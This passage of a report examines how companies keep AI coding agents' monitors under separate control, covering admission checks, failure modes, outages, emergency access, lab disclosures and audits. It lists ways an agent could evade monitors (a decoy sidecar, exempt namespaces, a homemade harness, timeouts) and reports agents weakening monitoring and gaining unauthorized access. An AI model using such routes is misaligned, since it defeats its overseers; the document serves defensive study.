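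Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* distinguishes mutating webhooks, which can alter a request, from validating webhooks, which can only accept or reject it. A company could use both when somebody starts an agent:

1. An engineer or a program asks the platform to start a Pod containing the harness.
2. A mutating webhook adds the monitor as a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the first.
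3. A validating webhook rejects the Pod if the monitor is missing or its digest doesn't match an approved release.
4. The platform starts the Pod and gives it the credentials it needs.

The third step is necessary because mutating webhooks run in no fixed order, and a later one may undo the addition. Comparing digests in this step also detects fake sidecars. To avoid adding the same sidecar twice, a webhook may skip any Pod that already has a container with the sidecar's name, so an agent could start a Pod without a monitor by including an idle container of that name.

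If the monitor works at a gateway outside the Pod, as in the running example, the launch check should instead confirm that the Pod can reach the agent's tools only through the gateway.

Some Pods bypass these checks by design. Kubernetes advises administrators to exempt the webhook's own namespace (a named section of the platform), because a webhook that checks its own Pods can prevent itself from restarting. Two webhooks that check each other's Pods can also block each other from restarting if both go down. A machine can also start a "static" Pod from its own local files, and a webhook that edits the platform's record of that Pod does not change the Pod itself. The agent's credentials therefore must not let it create Pods in an exempt namespace or write to the files that define static Pods. Only trusted people should be able to edit the webhooks' configuration, which belongs in the protected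 set.

A launch check also doesn't cover what happens later. Google Cloud's continuous validation regularly logs running Pods that break the current policy. If a company starts to require a newer monitor on Tuesday, the log will list the agents that started on Monday with the old one, but somebody still has to restart them.

A monitor may be running but not working. The idle monitor in the opening example was running normally, so it would have passed a check for its presence. The company can test the monitor by sending it a forbidden call every hour, aimed at a dummy database, and stopping the agent if the monitor lets the call through. This test would have revealed the fault within an hour. It detects any fault that affects the test call, including one caused by an agent's own edits of the kind OpenAI disclosed.

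### Agents that start other agents

An agent may start other agents to share its work. One agent at Anthropic did this, starting them with their permission checks switched off. If an agent has to request each new Pod from the platform, its request goes through the same launch check as an engineer's. The new agent should also get no permissions that the first one lacks, because otherwise the first could delegate tasks it is forbidden to do itself.

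But an agent can start another agent without a new Pod. If it has an API key for a model, it can write a short script that sends the model a task, runs the commands in the reply and repeats. This script is a new harness, but it runs inside the existing sandbox, so the platform receives no launch request and doesn't check the new harness.

But the script still has to call a model, so a company can check for controls at that point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company is building controls on its internal inference, the running of its models for its own staff. These are meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than those the company had just introduced. One of those mitigations is a classifier for high-risk tests that detects attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks the action before it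 runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The plan followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on that environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. A control on inference would add a second layer that does not depend on whoever set up the environment.

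Anthropic has not described the design. The inference service might answer an agent only if the request carries a credential that the platform issues after a successful launch check. That should stop an employee who starts an old script without thinking. It would be weaker against an agent that copied the credential from an approved harness, but Anthropic's stated aim is only to prevent accidents. A company that rents its model from a developer can do something similar by keeping the key to the model in the gateway, where the agent cannot read it.

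Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. The escape attempt is a launch check on whether the sandbox works. It is too slow to repeat for every coding task, but a company could run it on each new version of the sandbox.

### When the agent's tools and its monitor do not match

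Suppose the company from the running example gives its agent a tool for issuing refunds. On Monday, the agent pipeline ships the tool, and the control pipeline ships a line in the permission file that allows it. The monitor checks each tool's log for suspicious patterns, such as repeated refunds to one customer, but it can't yet read the new tool's log. On Thursday, the control team releases a version that can read it. At 50 refunds a day, the agent issues about 150 that the monitor never examines.

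This is version skew, a mismatch that arises when a company updates a control and the system it oversees at different times. Nobody did anything wrong in either pipeline. The approvers could see that the permission line was correct, but nobody had asked them whether the monitor was ready.

The company has several remedies:

| Remedy | What would happen on Monday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility test | The test runs the new tool with the monitor now in production, finds that the monitor misses a planted bad refund, and blocks the release | It finds only the mismatches that somebody thought to test |
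| Minimum control version | The launch check refuses to start an agent with the refund tool unless its monitor is recent enough | Somebody has to set the right minimum, and running agents keep their old monitor |
| Holding back the agent's release | The whole service waits until Thursday | Unrelated improvements wait too |

Delaying only the permission line is a less disruptive way to hold the agent back. The service can ship on Monday with the tool included but unusable, and the control team can allow the tool on Thursday in the same release as the new monitor. The other two remedies are still useful because the compatibility test shows that the company needs to wait, and the minimum version catches machines that didn't receive Thursday's release. The minimum has to be in the protected set, since an agent that could lower it could keep an old monitor.

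Skew can also occur when the monitor is ahead. In the opening example, the control team agreed to write a monitor that reads the new `commands` list. If that monitor reads only the list, it will block every agent session that started before the service's release and still sends the old `command` field. It will also block everything if the company has to roll back the service. The monitor needs to read both formats until no old version is running, then stop accepting the old format, because an unused format gives attackers one more thing to try.

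The platform that controls run on can also change. Kubernetes added sidecar containers to its description of Pods in version 1.29, and it warns that webhooks written for earlier versions may not handle such additions properly. It recommends testing webhooks before each upgrade in a staging environment, a copy of production with no real users. Safeguards may similarly fail to handle a new model properly, even if no format changes, because the company tuned them to the previous model. Systems-safety analysis has also identified this hazard.

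### Failing closed or open

Sooner or later the monitor will crash or take too long to answer. The gateway can then fail closed and stop the agent's tool calls, or fail open and carry them out unchecked.

Failing open is dangerous if the agent can cause the failure. Kubernetes treats a webhook that times out as failed, and a gateway would probably treat its monitor the same way. An agent could then get a command past the monitor by making the command too long to check in time. It might do so by accident, and find that long commands succeed more often.

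When a system fails closed, the agents stop whenever the monitor is down. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time would stop them for about ten minutes a week, which most companies could tolerate. At 99%, it would stop them for about 100 minutes a week, and engineers would soon ask for a way to bypass it. A company that wants to fail closed therefore has to spend money on keeping the monitor available, for instance by running several copies.

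Some components can fail open while others fail closed. Kubernetes rejects requests by default when a webhook fails, but its documentation recommends letting mutating webhooks fail open and having a validating check inspect the result. If the webhook that adds a monitor to each Pod breaks, Pods that already include one can still start. The validating check rejects Pods without a monitor, so only that check has to fail closed.

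The choice can also vary with the action. If the monitor fails, the gateway could let the agent keep reading code and running tests in its sandbox but hold every refund and deployment. This seems a reasonable default for most coding agents, since holding an action usually causes nothing worse than delay. It is less suitable for an agent that repairs outages, because a delay there may do more harm than an unchecked command.

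### Three outages from protective updates

Safety controls have to change quickly when somebody finds a new attack, so teams may want to give them a faster release route with fewer steps. Two security companies did this and caused large outages. Neither case involved an AI agent, and neither company built its fast route to protect the controls from interference, but the outages show what can happen when protective updates skip the usual tests and stages.

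CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two routes for updating it. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which defines the behaviour the sensor looks for, went from the cloud straight to customers' machines, even if they had chosen to stay on an older version of the sensor.

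CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor release in February 2024. A definition file specified 21 inputs for a new kind of detection rule, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Every test used a wildcard for the last input, which matches any value, so the sensor never read it. The first four rules sent to customers also used a wildcard there, and they worked. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st value. The program that validated new rules relied on the definition file, so it passed the rule. The sensor then read past the end of its data and, because part of it runs in the core of Windows, crashed the whole computer.

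CrowdStrike had released the rule partly because it trusted the validator and earlier rules had caused no trouble. Neither was good evidence that the rule was safe, because the validator was built on the same wrong assumption as the rule, and the earlier rules had never used the faulty part. The mismatch resembled version skew, although it had been there from the start and became visible only when one side changed.

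Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. As part of that work, a model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. According to Cloudflare (2025), its systems rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200, and the software that read it crashed instead of rejecting the file.

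The database change reached only some machines at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the updates and restored an old file.

The second outage began with a change that did go through the proper stages. Cloudflare (2025) was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a newly published vulnerability. An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, so engineers switched it off through a global configuration system that reached every server within seconds. The off switch had worked before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the older version of the software for years.

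| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | Detection rules sent from the cloud to customers' machines | A bot-detection file sent to the whole network every few minutes | A global settings system that took seconds |
| Fault | A rule used an input that the sensor did not supply | Duplicate rows pushed the file over a size limit | Switching off a test tool exposed an old bug |
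| Duration | 78 minutes until CrowdStrike withdrew the rule, and ten days until about 99% of sensors were back online | About three hours for most traffic, and five and a half for everything | About 25 minutes |
| Scale | About 8.5 million Windows devices | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic | About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic |
| Main remedy | Tests of every new rule, a check on the number of inputs, and staged rollout | Staged rollout of settings, and safer behaviour when a file is invalid | The same programme, which was unfinished when this outage occurred |

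Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The damage was still severe because the affected companies ran many critical services. The outage lasted much longer than the faulty rule was available, because withdrawing the rule did not help computers that crashed every time they started. Some customers had to delete the file containing it from each machine by hand.

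### Separate approval, equal caution

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, traces both of its failures to the same gap. New software had to pass several tests on small groups of users before it reached everyone, and a bad release could be reversed automatically, but changes to settings skipped these safeguards. Cloudflare concluded that it should treat settings changes as cautiously as software releases, and that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

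A company's control pipeline should have its own approvers and credentials. It should test releases at least as strictly as the agent pipeline does and roll them out in stages. Stricter tests may be justified, because a monitor that fails closed can stop every agent in the company at once.

Staged rollout limits the damage from faults that nobody predicted. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the machines it eventually reached, and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But while a protective update moves through its stages, most machines lack the protection, and an attacker may use the delay. A company can shorten the stages during an attack. Even a stage of a few minutes would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because it crashed computers immediately.

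An agent's monitor is harder to roll out in stages because its worst fault is approving everything, which causes neither the errors nor the delays that automatic rollback usually looks for. Real blocks are too rare to reveal this fault. If 1% of the example company's 2,000 daily calls go to the new version, it checks 20 calls a day, and at Anthropic's reported rate a healthy monitor would block one of them only about every six years. Each stage therefore needs planted calls that the monitor should block. The company can also run the old and new versions on the same calls and compare their decisions before the new one takes over.

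These tests should include variations on each planted call. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the last field, so repeating them could not have revealed the fault. The company has since added tests that use a specific value in every field.

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they receive new rules. A company should be more careful about letting the team that runs an agent choose when the agent's monitor is updated, because a busy team might postpone updates indefinitely. The company could let the team choose the day but require a minimum version by a deadline.

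In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. A new system, Snapstone, now releases settings gradually and reverses them if the network's health declines. If a server receives a file it can't use, it keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". If no old file is available, it fails open or closed, depending on the product. Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages. This is plausible because the faults were so specific, but it is the company's own judgement.

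Failing stale, which means keeping the last valid file when a new one is rejected, suits bot detection, where an hour-old file is nearly as good as a new one, but it is risky for an agent's permission file. Suppose the control team removes the refund tool on Tuesday because the agent has been misusing it, but the new file contains a typo. The gateway rejects the file and keeps Monday's version, so the agent goes on issuing refunds. The gateway should therefore alert the control team whenever it rejects a file. It should also treat the old file as expired after a short time, say an hour, and then fail closed.

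### Emergency changes

A strict control pipeline can hinder the response to an emergency. In both of its outages, Cloudflare's security systems prevented staff from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal tools were down because they depended on the network that had failed. Companies call an emergency access procedure "break glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. Cloudflare's procedure lets certain people raise their own access to fix a severe problem, but only a handful could use it before the outages. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026.

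Wider emergency access also gives an agent more accounts it might use to bypass its controls. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes how a user can bypass the admission check by adding a label to the Pod's specification. Coding agents often write these specifications, so a company needs another rule to stop an agent from adding the label itself.

Emergency access is safer if it expires automatically, because people forget to remove it once the problem is over. Granting it should also require two people, neither acting on the agent's suggestion alone, because even an agent that is only trying to fix an outage may recommend switching off the monitor that is slowing it down.

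The two-person rule can be looser for changes that restrict the agent. If an engineer wrongly removes the refund tool at 3 a.m., some customers wait until morning for their money, whereas wrongly granting it could lose the company money it can't get back. She should therefore be able to stop the agent or remove a permission on her own, but need a member of the control team to restart the agent or restore the permission.

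A program can check that a change to a simple permission file only tightens it by confirming that the old file already allowed every action the new one allows. Removing refunds passes this test, but replacing refunds with emails to customers fails it, even though the list doesn't grow. No such test exists for the monitor's code, and a change that looks restrictive can weaken oversight, for example by revoking the credential that the monitor uses to read logs. Changes to code should therefore always count as loosening.

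Changes that tighten controls also need testing. CrowdStrike's faulty rule was meant to detect more attacks, and Cloudflare's off switch failed because nobody had tried it on that type of rule. A company should rehearse its stop switch on every kind of task the agent does, including moving records between databases, where a sudden stop could leave the records split between the two.

The company might sort its emergency changes like this:

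| Change | Who can approve it | Testing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent or removing a permission | Any engineer on duty | Rehearsed in advance | Until the control team reverses it |
| Returning to the previous monitor | One control-team member | Already passed before its first release | A few days |
| Releasing new monitor code | Two control-team members | All the usual tests, with shorter stages | Permanent if it passes a later review |
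| Granting a permission or bypassing the monitor | Two control-team members | A test of the exact change, and a log of every action | A few hours, then it lapses automatically |

The launch check may refuse old versions, so the company has to plan ahead if it wants to be able to return to the previous monitor. If it sets the minimum allowed version one release behind the latest, the previous monitor is still available when the new one fails. When a release fixes a serious vulnerability, the control team should raise the minimum at once, even though it can then no longer go back. If the new monitor then failed, the team would have to fail closed or write another fix.

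Someone who wasn't involved in the emergency should review each change within a day or two, confirm that temporary access has ended and check what the agent did in the meantime. The reviews also show how often people use the procedure. If engineers bypass the monitor every week because it keeps timing out, the company has a reliability problem, and the bypass has become a second, less careful way of changing controls.

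## What frontier AI developers disclose about their own practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use agents to write their own code, so each has to decide who may change the controls on those agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not known to have publicly described a fully separate control pipeline with its own approvers and credentials. They have described parts of one, though some of these are still plans. They may do more than they publish, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker.

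### Who reviews changes and who has access

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) collects what the three companies had published about safeguards on their internal agents; its latest dated source is from May 2026. Most of the detail on code review comes from Anthropic, where people review code before it enters the shared codebases. An AI reviewer also checks changes, mainly those to infrastructure, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently. Controls in research code may therefore get less review. Anthropic's August report lists pull-request reviews among its "blocking interventions", so the company intends them to stop bad changes, not just report them.

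Anthropic also runs invariant tests on security-relevant code. These flag any change that alters a fixed property, such as which files a program can access. Of the practices in the collected material, this comes closest to special treatment for controls. In the opening example, a test requiring the monitor to block calls it cannot read would have flagged the agent's four-line change. But Carlucci and colleagues found no public information on who decides what these tests check. An agent that could edit the tests could remove the relevant one in the same commit as its change to the monitor.

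Anthropic requires more than one person to authorise access to its most sensitive resources. It designed its security to withstand unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones, and it is unclear which kind an agent resembles. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, as better than earlier models at working around restrictions.

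Anthropic also stated there that Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls. This closes one obvious way for an agent to loosen its own limits, but the statement does not mention monitors or permission files. Anthropic added that it could not rely on the model's limited permissions alone to rule out any of the risks it considered. Its April assessment also excludes "honest mistakes", although in February Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in the threat. The newer assessment might therefore not cover the agent's edit in the opening example, which was an honest mistake.

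According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in March that its internal coding agents could read the code of their own safeguards and might try to modify it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its monitoring, which shows that the concern was justified.

Most of the approvals OpenAI describes are for models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. Both reviews evaluate the safeguards along with the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a board committee may oversee it. For its Astra model, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. These reviews are valuable, but they take place when a model moves to a new stage, and somebody can edit a monitor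 without moving the model.

OpenAI has also let the users of an agent overrule a control. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because of failures its tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session. Users can resume the work if they judge the alarm to be false. They know the task best, but they also requested the work, and GitHub would not let them approve the resulting pull request.

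OpenAI later adopted a stricter rule for security alerts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. If its safety and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the flagged process.

There is much less detail about Google DeepMind. Carlucci and colleagues sort the safeguards into five groups and cite DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for only two of them, security and governance. They take the detail on code review, monitoring and sandboxes from Anthropic and OpenAI. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. The rule covers decisions about a risky model but doesn't specify who may change a sandbox or a monitor. Google describes Binary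 Authorization far more precisely, but doesn't present it as a control on DeepMind's agents.

### Plans that are not yet practice

In September, OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, and do not cover the agents that employees and customers use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI was listing them among the processes it had introduced.

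OpenAI suggests keeping transcripts of what agents do in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them afterwards. This would prevent an agent from altering the log to hide its actions, and an engineer from altering it by accident. But it would protect only existing entries. Somebody could still stop new ones from being written, as happened at Anthropic when the flag switched off both the classifiers and their log.

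The published answers to some basic questions differ a good deal in status:

| Question | Public answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person review agent-written code? | At Anthropic, yes, before it enters the shared codebases | Practice |
| Can the agent manage access controls? | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no permission to do so | Practice |
| Does wider use of a model need approval? | OpenAI requires a safety review between stages | Practice |
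| Can anyone alter the record of an agent's actions? | OpenAI recommends write-once storage during reinforcement learning | Plan |
| Can staff run agents with outdated safeguards? | Anthropic is building controls on inference to prevent this | Plan |
| Who writes the rules that sandboxes and access controls enforce? | None in the sources collected up to May 2026 | Silence |
| Do changes to a monitor have their own approvers and release credentials? | None known | Silence |

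### Three safety methods applied to a generic developer

Carlucci and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford, at SaferAI and independently, wanted to find out whether methods from older safety-critical industries could reveal loss-of-control risks that tests of a model miss. They define loss of control as a state where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

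They combined the published material into a description of one imaginary company whose engineers use a coding agent. They assumed that this company already had human review, monitoring, restricted access and at least some sandboxes, and asked what could still go wrong. They used three methods:

| Method | Question | How they applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Is the published scheme of control complete? | They listed 21 control relationships, recorded who acts, on what and with what feedback, and marked whatever the sources left out |
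| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could a controller's action, or failure to act, become dangerous? | They considered actions that somebody takes wrongly, omits, mistimes or ends at the wrong moment, and traced possible causes |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could harm arise even if every part works acceptably? | They linked six activities, such as writing code and merging it, and asked what happens when several are barely good enough at once |

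The findings on who is responsible for what come from STECA. Published documents describe in fair detail how policies are enforced, through access controls, lists of permitted commands, invariant tests and sandboxes, but none names the person or team that writes those policies. This matters because code reviewers look at one change at a time. Each request to make one more website reachable from the sandbox may be reasonable, but after thirty of them the sandbox may no longer confine the agent, and without an owner for the policy, nobody is responsible for checking.

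Four of the 21 control relationships had no named person or team at all:

- keeping the agent's access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in who may change how widely a company uses a model. An executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart who can withdraw that authorisation. Their own table also gives the safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of larger decisions about scaling, but the sources name no one who can pull back a model already in use when confidence in it drops. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has since filled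 part of this gap by giving its safety and research teams a deadline after which a flagged process stops.

The STPA analysis found ways for a sound control to act too late. For example, the safety team may correctly decide to stop an agent, but the agent finishes its harmful work while the team waits for a manager's required approval. Or the warning may sit in a queue and reach the team an hour later. In both cases, nobody has made a mistake and no component has broken. This supports letting any engineer on duty stop an agent without anyone else's approval.

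### How working controls can weaken

Using FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns in which ordinary work gradually or suddenly weakens a company's safeguards. They did not consider separate pipelines, so the last column goes beyond their study:

| Pattern | How it happens | Would a control pipeline help? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows | Partly. It would record each exception, but somebody must still review the total |
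| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight, while the safeguards still suit the old one | Only if the company treats a new model as a reason to review its controls |
| Codebase saturation | The agent's own tests and documentation become the standard for judging its later work | Yes for the controls' tests, if they are in the protected set, but not for the rest of the code |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation with the code and confirms that the two match | Not by itself, because the control pipeline's approver could read the same explanation |

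Correlated drift, in which several safeguards loosen together, is a risk for any company that relies on layers of protection. In the study's model, one set of policies determines the developers' coding standards, the agent's sandbox, the review requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds. A company under pressure to ship faster, or tired of false alarms, is likely to relax all of them in the same period. The safeguards can then fail for the same reason, even if a different team maintains each one. Separate credentials would not prevent this if the control pipeline's approvers felt the same pressure. An expiry date on every exception would help more, because someone would have to justify renewing it.

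A model swap is sudden, and a pipeline that checks only for edits to controls would not react to it. Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement that fits this problem better: the company must detect when a model's abilities or freedom to act exceed what the safeguards can handle, and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model. In the running example, the launch check could enforce this by blocking any model that the control team has not yet tested with the current monitor.

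Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may anchor on the agent's description of a change, reading "updates the monitor to the new format" and checking the code for exactly that. According to the study, Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors reviewed coding sessions after they had ended. A monitor's warning could therefore arrive after the change had been merged, leaving the reviewer to rely mainly on the agent's explanation of what had happened. Both companies have since added faster monitoring.

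### How much weight the study can bear

The findings about missing owners are the firmest, because anyone can check them against the documents. But they cover only what companies publish, and each company may well have someone who owns the sandbox policy without disclosing that person's name or title.

The four patterns are closer to hypotheses than to findings, because Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs at a real company. FRAM is meant for people who can watch work being done, but the team had only descriptions of how the work should go. They declined to rank the patterns by likelihood or severity because the data for that is not public. They note that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same sources. The team also used language models to generate some of the candidate scenarios and patterns, which may have skewed what it considered.

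A further limit of FRAM is that it assumes everyone in the system is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately tried to escape its controls would break that assumption, so the method cannot show how the safeguards would perform against such an agent. The team also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other, about decay in the control infrastructure, because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

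### What METR could and could not check

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, says the company's risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

Anthropic gave its most detailed access for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report and a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found significant weaknesses in the report's reasoning.

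Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In its external review, METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only when the company followed up. In a separate review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion about automated research but judged its evidence inadequate, and based its own agreement partly on evidence from after the model's release.

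METR had much less opportunity to check who can change a control. The March review lists documents, Anthropic's answers, outside research and tests of models as evidence, but no inspection of repository rules, deployment credentials or approval records. METR recommended that Anthropic red-team its pull-request review, so it had presumably not yet seen convincing results from such a test. METR also advised using several different AI models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

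In the draft METR first read, Anthropic expected Claude Opus 4.6 to get no more security permissions than a single employee unless Anthropic added further safeguards. METR mostly agreed, but thought the agent probably had far more places to look for a weakness than any one employee.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the company's argument made sense, but not whether its account of its own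 safeguards was accurate.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both the March and October reviews. METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about the model's training, and made no redactions in October. There is no sign that the veto changed METR's conclusions, but needing the company's permission to publish makes a reviewer less independent. METR wants to limit this right to redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. Such access could let a reviewer test the merge rule on a monitor directly.

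### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places several duties on large AI developers. As Carlucci and colleagues describe it, a developer has to:

- publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk
- assess and manage catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight
- produce quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use
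- report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent
- protect whistleblowers who raise safety concerns

The code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the EU's AI Act also expects developers to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks, meaning the most serious risks from their most capable models. In these accounts, neither regime requires developers to release controls independently of the agents those controls constrain.

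SB 53 comes closer to requiring separate pipelines, because developers must assess the risk of a model circumventing oversight, which includes an agent disabling its own monitor. But a developer could decide that strict review in a shared pipeline is enough, or argue that its current model is very unlikely to try this. Either answer might satisfy a duty to assess and manage the risk without giving the control its own approvers or credentials.

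The documents companies write for regulators may also cover only part of what the companies do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal use that carries a risk of circumventing oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its main safety policy includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and does not design its risk reports to cover every legal requirement.

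Carlucci and colleagues argue that regulators need regular figures on how safeguards perform, because a published framework cannot show drift. They suggest reporting the number and age of permission exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the volume of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. Companies would publish summaries and share the full data confidentially with an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could also ask each company for a list of every account, human or agent, that can change a monitor or approve such a change. The list could stay confidential, and the auditor could check it against the system's actual permissions.

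## What the separation costs in time, staff and speed

At a company with a well-run control pipeline, few people can change a monitor, and most of them have other work. The demand on their time is probably the largest burden of the separation. Other burdens fall on teams that see little benefit from it.

### Who bears each cost

| Cost | Who bears it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| A second build server, signing key, admission check and gateway | The team that runs the company's infrastructure | The number of separate systems that need controls |
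| A standing team of approvers | The company, and the teams that lose experienced engineers to it | The number of protected changes and the hours of cover |
| Slower fixes to the controls | Anyone the control protects, and engineers whose agents a faulty control blocks | The length of the approvers' queue |
| Changes that need both pipelines | The product team and the customers waiting for its feature | How often the agent's tools change |
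| Pressure to grant exceptions | The approvers, who have to refuse their colleagues | Every delay in the rows above |

The infrastructure is mostly a fixed cost. A company needs the same build server and signing key whether it makes one protected change a month or fifty a week, so this cost is hardest on small companies.

The cost of approvers depends on how many changes they review. Suppose two members of the control team read each change together and take 48 minutes on average. If they do nothing else, they can review 50 changes in a 40-hour week. The company pays two full salaries for this and needs at least a third person, because nobody may approve a change that they wrote or requested. Covering nights and weekends costs more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one approver on shift at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Most companies would probably have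 approvers on call at home instead, which is cheaper but slower.

The burden of coordination falls mainly on the product teams. When the company in the running example held back its refund tool from Monday to Thursday, the team that built the tool lost three days. The delay also prevented about 150 unchecked refunds, but nobody could see that benefit because the refunds never happened. Requests for exceptions involve a similar imbalance. The engineer who asks has a deadline and a waiting customer, while the approver can only point to something that might go wrong.

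### How long a change waits

A simple model from queueing theory gives a rough idea of the delay. If the approvers can handle *μ* changes a week and *λ* arrive, the mean time from submission to decision, in weeks, is

*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

For approvers who can handle 50 changes in a five-day week, this gives:

| Changes arriving per week | Mean time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
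|---|---|---|
| 24 | About an hour and a half | 1 |
| 40 | Half a working day | 4 |
| 45 | One day | 9 |
| 48 | Two and a half days | 24 |
| 49 | Five days | 49 |
| More than 50 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise by a fifth, from 40 to 48 changes a week, the average delay becomes five times as long. At 40 a week, the approvers can handle ten more changes than arrive, so they can clear a backlog of 20 in about two weeks. At 48, they can handle only two more, and the same backlog takes ten weeks. Some changes also take much longer than average. If the approvers take changes in order, one in ten takes nearly six working days or more at 48 arrivals a week.

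The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and join a single queue. It also assumes that the approvers act as one unit, reviewing one change at a time, and that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly 48 minutes, the mean delay at 48 arrivals would fall from two and a half days to about 1.3. But agents may open several pull requests at once, which makes the wait longer. The exact figures therefore matter less than how steeply the delay rises near the limit.

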